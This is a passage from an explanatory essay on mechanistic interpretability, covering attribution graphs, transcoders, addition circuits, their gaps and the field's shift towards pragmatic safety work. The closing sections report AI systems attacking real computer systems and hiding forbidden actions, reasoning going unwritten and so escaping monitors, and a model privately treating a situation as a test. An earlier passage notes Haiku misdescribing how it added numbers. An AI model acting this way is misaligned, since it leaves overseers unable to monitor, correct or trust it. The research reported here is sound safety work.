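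Planning of this kind most likely depends on scale. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) supports this, since simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in larger models but not in smaller ones. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, and according to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the Haiku result from start to finish.

### Adding two numbers

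For 36+59, Haiku's graph splits into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to reach "the sum is near 92". Another finds the last digit through a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The two results combine to give 95.

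Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6. The path for the last digit collapsed, the path for the size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. If suppressing the final 9 had likewise made Haiku add 6 to 6, the answer would have been 92, but it was 91. There is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the account of what happens within each is only approximate.

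When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method doesn't match the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-plus-9 feature active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, as the model predicted the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the team replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is some of the best evidence in either paper that a circuit component has the same function in very different contexts.

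### What one graph can establish

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew the published examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they wrote, they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They called the examples "existence proofs". The examples are enough to support the weak version of the claim in *Zoom In*, but they provide little evidence for the strong version, which covers the whole network.

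A graph for one prompt is also weaker evidence than a circuit read from weights. A curve detector's weights are the same for every photograph, so we can use an account of them to predict how it will respond to any photograph. An edge in an attribution graph depends on how active the source was on one prompt and where the model attended, and the error corrections are specific to that prompt. A small change in wording could alter all of these. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, writing on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, call such graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57+39 but doesn't directly show how it computes x+y. They also say that other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, while the graphs show only separate table entries.

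Transcoders do have fixed weights between features, which would be the natural equivalent of the weights in InceptionV1. Leaving attention aside, the weight V between features s and t is the sum of what s writes in the layers between them, multiplied by what t reads. The trouble is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many large weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

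V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large body of text. Restricting the analysis to features active on addition problems also helped, and most of the connections between those features made sense. Among other features, the team found most fixed connections hard to understand.

The adjusted weights have since served a narrower purpose, which is to explain why features that look alike can affect a model's answers differently. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two features that both seemed to be about the colour green, judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. Both were active when the team asked a model for the colour of grass, but suppressing only one of them changed the answer, from green to red. According to the adjusted weights, the feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, while the other fed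 into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing the other feature changed the answer when the team asked for the code for green.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where suppressing only one feature in each group changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 meant that it always put the right one first, and random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 from the activating text alone, 0.381 when it could also see the downstream connections, and 0.355 when it was given the words that each feature promotes as well. The first score is close to chance partly because the team had chosen features that looked alike. The gain is modest and the sample is small, but the result is evidence that a feature's place in a circuit carries information about what the feature does that its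 label leaves out.

### Replications and a challenge

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind rebuilt the method for open models and collected their results on Neuronpedia. Much as in Haiku, a prompt about Dallas activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features in Gemma-2-2B, alongside shortcuts. Goodfire used the method on the older model GPT-2 to study how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. It found rough rules, including a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graphs generally made sense but had missing and uninterpretable parts, and that the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than Haiku's. These results are good evidence that the method works on other models, but weaker evidence that independent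 researchers would reach the same conclusions, because the method's inventors took part.

The edges in an attribution graph predict the effect of a change by adjusting the features that were already active, so they miss any features that the change switches on or off. Li (2026) tested how often this happens in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using five public pairs of sparse autoencoders on neighbouring layers of Pythia, a family of small open models. These autoencoders keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring features for each token and set the rest to zero. Switching off one feature changed which features were kept in the next layer in 74–89% of cases.

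On the main pair, the standard graph's predictions of the next layer's features had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Li's "margin graph", which recalculates which features are active, reduced this to 0.121. But the standard graph did better when Li put the predicted features back into the model to test how well they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs. Its average error was 0.146, compared with 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the real model, a shift in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancels much of the effect of features switching on and off. The margin graph includes the switching but omits this shift.

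The standard graph can therefore be badly wrong about which features respond to a change and still be the better guide to the model's answer. It is uncertain how far this applies to Haiku. Each feature in Anthropic's transcoders has its own threshold and doesn't compete for a fixed number of places. Li found an error of only 0.075 for the standard graph on a pair of autoencoders without such competition. But those autoencoders used an ordinary ReLU, which lets activations rise smoothly from zero, while Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which makes a feature's activation jump as soon as it crosses its threshold.

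## What do the circuits leave out, and how does Anthropic deal with it?

Even a perfectly accurate attribution graph could show only the features its transcoder has learned, and the model may have far more. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah called the missing features a kind of "dark matter". He noted that a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these. This suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion, and that the missing ones are much rarer in the training text than those already found. Claude also knew who Olah was, although the team was nowhere near extracting a "Chris Olah" feature.

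The estimate assumes that each thing a model knows about has its own feature. If a model can represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, far fewer features are missing. Olah presented the idea only as a possibility, and added that each such feature would matter less because it is so rarely active. Extracting them would require methods that are orders of magnitude more efficient, and he was very uncertain whether this could be done.

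In a companion note, *The Next Five Hurdles*, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem. By mid-2024, researchers had made enough progress on it for him to look at the obstacles beyond it. He was fairly optimistic about these because researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had held up much of the work that depended on it. Understanding the network would still be a separate task after these obstacles were overcome.

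Enlarging the transcoder to capture missing features worsens the problem of overly specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A specific feature can also take over cases from a general one, leaving the general feature to represent something like American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Grouping related features by hand works around this, but it is slow and probably loses information. Ameisen and colleagues expected a real solution to need a hierarchy of features, from broad to narrow.

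Some features may also be continuous shapes in several dimensions rather than single directions. The days of the week may form one such shape if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to this with little change, as long as the representations of different features add together and a more intense feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Otherwise, he wrote, basic questions such as how to think about weights are open again.

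### What the transcoder fails to reproduce

Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" more broadly, for all the mechanisms that stay hidden because the transcoder doesn't fully reproduce the model's activations. Rare features are only part of this. Missing a feature that is active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, so a transcoder could have a tiny error and still lack most of the features in Olah's estimate. A large error on ordinary text can also come from common features that the transcoder represents badly.

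The error nodes in an attribution graph represent this error. They have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph avoids error nodes, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as follows:

- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the tokens of the prompt, averaged over nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
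- Replacement is the share of the paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features.

Suppose a node gets 0.5 and 0.3 of its input from two features and 0.2 from an error node, so features account for 80% of it. If every node in the graph is like this, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. But the replacement score falls as paths get longer, because only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced back through a chain of three steps without meeting an error node.

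On one example prompt, the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored nearly as well on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement. Path length could explain most of this gap. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones, and for those lengths the calculation above would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40. The cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it may shorten some paths by skipping steps that the model really takes.

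Neither score measures whether the unexplained part matters. Suppose the node in the example is a feature with a threshold of 0.9. Its inputs add up to 1.0, so it is active. Without the error node, they would add up to 0.8 and the feature would be inactive. Every effect the feature has therefore depends on the unexplained fifth of its input.

In some graphs the error nodes hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and odd capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was very unlike the transcoder's usual training text. It is still a problem for safety work, where strange prompts like this are often the ones that need explaining.

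Pruning a graph to make it readable removes still more. For another prompt, about an acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the published papers show even less. The team chose not to score them because they leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

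Bushnaq, who had estimated how much a single autoencoder damages a language model, added that circuits require autoencoders at several layers at once, which could do more damage. Nanda agreed that reconstruction was poor but replied that the damage is difficult to convert into lost computing power because the right scaling curve is hard to find. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. The examples from Haiku partly support this guess, since the team found mechanisms that passed tests on the original model even though the transcoder's error was over 20%.

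People can also misinterpret a feature when the feature itself is fine. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because they had judged it by the text around it. They tested it on every two-digit addition problem and found that it was for adding a 6 to a 9. No such complete test exists for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request.

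### Why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, which can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had explained this mechanism in 2021 with induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method could be seen as a step backwards here.

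The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When the team asked Haiku for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature for tokens following "(B)" was active, but not how it knew that option B, 1945, was correct. The team then found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and experiments showed that these played a crucial role. The team could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

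The usual tests can't reveal this gap, because the team also kept the attention patterns fixed when it changed features in the original model. This prevented any of those changes from shifting the model's attention to other tokens.

One possible repair starts from the attention score before the softmax, xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ. If each x is approximately a sum of feature directions d multiplied by their activations a, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

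Σₛ Σₜ aₛ aₜ (dₛᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₜ)

Here s indexes the features at token i, and t indexes those at token j. A large positive term means the model attends from i to j partly because features s and t are present. In the "Aunt Sally" case, one hopes to find a large term pairing "the current token is Aunt" with "the previous token was Aunt".

The difficulty is the number of terms. Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features on each token, so one head and one pair of tokens can produce around 55,000 terms. Ameisen and colleagues also suspected that several heads may share one job, so examining a single head could be misleading. They called attention one of the most important directions for future work, and Anthropic has since worked on tracing attention through interactions between features.

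### Suppressed features and interference weights

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer, researchers have to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but an attribution graph normally includes only active features. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work well when a researcher already has a suspicion to test, but less well for finding the relevant features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

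In principle, the transcoder's fixed weights could reveal such suppression on every prompt at once. The obstacle is interference weights, which are apparent connections between features that arise only because the features' directions overlap.

Ameisen and colleagues' correction, which multiplies each weight by how strongly the two features it connects are active together, introduces its own errors. Many extremely small weights became large after the adjustment, which suggests that the result often reflects which features occur together more than how they are connected. The correction also can't distinguish perfect suppression from interference. If feature s always switches off feature t, the two are never active together, so E[aₛaₜ] and the adjusted weight are both zero, however strong the real connection is.

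### The same output by a different route

A transcoder could reproduce every activation on its training text perfectly and still compute them differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for computing them the same way. They hoped to encourage it by training the transcoder on varied text and making it match every layer rather than only the final output, but they had no guarantee of it.

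Anthropic's comparison of transcoders shows how a cross-layer transcoder might misrepresent the model. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders for each layer also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforcing each other through the layers. This mutual reinforcement was missing from the cross-layer transcoder's graph. If it occurs in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

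To measure faithfulness more generally, the team made the same changes in the original model and the repaired replacement model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects, possibly because the replacement model freezes the normalisation factors.

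Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but didn't solve this. They predicted the size of a change's effects less accurately, and there were signs that they also predicted the direction slightly less accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a transcoder has found the right mechanism. The team hoped to train transcoders for faithfulness directly, or to find designs that are naturally more faithful.

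### How much of a network does one prediction need?

These gaps would matter less if a small part of the network accounted for nearly all of its output on any given prompt. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, tested this on ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each model as a graph whose edges are operations, such as an attention head moving information from one token to another, or an MLP layer updating a token. The graph has about 5 million edges for a 100-token text and a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Starting from the output, they added the edges that contributed most and checked how well the resulting subgraph reproduced the full model's predictions on sentences from Wikipedia.

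About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered 40–60% of the total probability across possible next tokens. A closer match needed about ten times as many edges. The small core of edges lay mostly in early layers, while the refinements came from many attention operations spread over later layers. Less certain predictions generally needed more edges.

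This is encouraging for explaining why a model's top answer was "Austin", but less so for a full account of the model, because much of the output depends on many small contributions. Olah and colleagues had a similar problem in 2020, when they couldn't explain many of the smaller weights in the curve circuit. The percentages also understate the task, since one per cent of 5 million edges is still 50,000, and a single edge can stand for an entire MLP layer with thousands of neurons. Kervadec and colleagues measured how much of the computation a prediction needs, but didn't test whether a person could understand it.

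### A change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has recently put less effort into closing these gaps. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team has historically focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards ways of describing model cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

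This is partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As reading a model's text becomes less reliable, inspecting its activations becomes more urgent. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has put considerable work into finding out why. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

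These reasons concern what safety work needs now, and they don't settle whether networks decompose into circuits. The team could believe the claim as firmly as ever and still decide that a complete decomposition would come too late to help. But the change suggests that attribution graphs don't yet answer questions about misbehaviour quickly and reliably, since there would be less need for other methods if they did.

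Some newer methods give up detail about mechanisms to describe more directly what a model represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

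The Jacobian lens is simpler and uses a single linear map for each intermediate layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. Researchers make each map by averaging Jacobians over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how much small changes in activations affect later activations. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, which groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version more reliably found the intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning.

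For the prompt about Dallas, a method of this kind might reveal that the model is representing Texas. An attribution graph also provides a hypothesis about which earlier features produced that representation and how it led to Austin. Knowing what the model represents is often enough for an auditor who wants to know whether it suspects a test, but only the hypothesis about how the features are connected bears directly on the claim about circuits.

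Researchers have continued to work on features and graphs alongside these methods. In Anthropic's June 2026 update, Kevin Der and colleagues in the fellows programme still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool", and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* extended attribution graphs to conversations of up to six turns.

Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year before Lindsey's post. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues described a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now judges its work by measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems.
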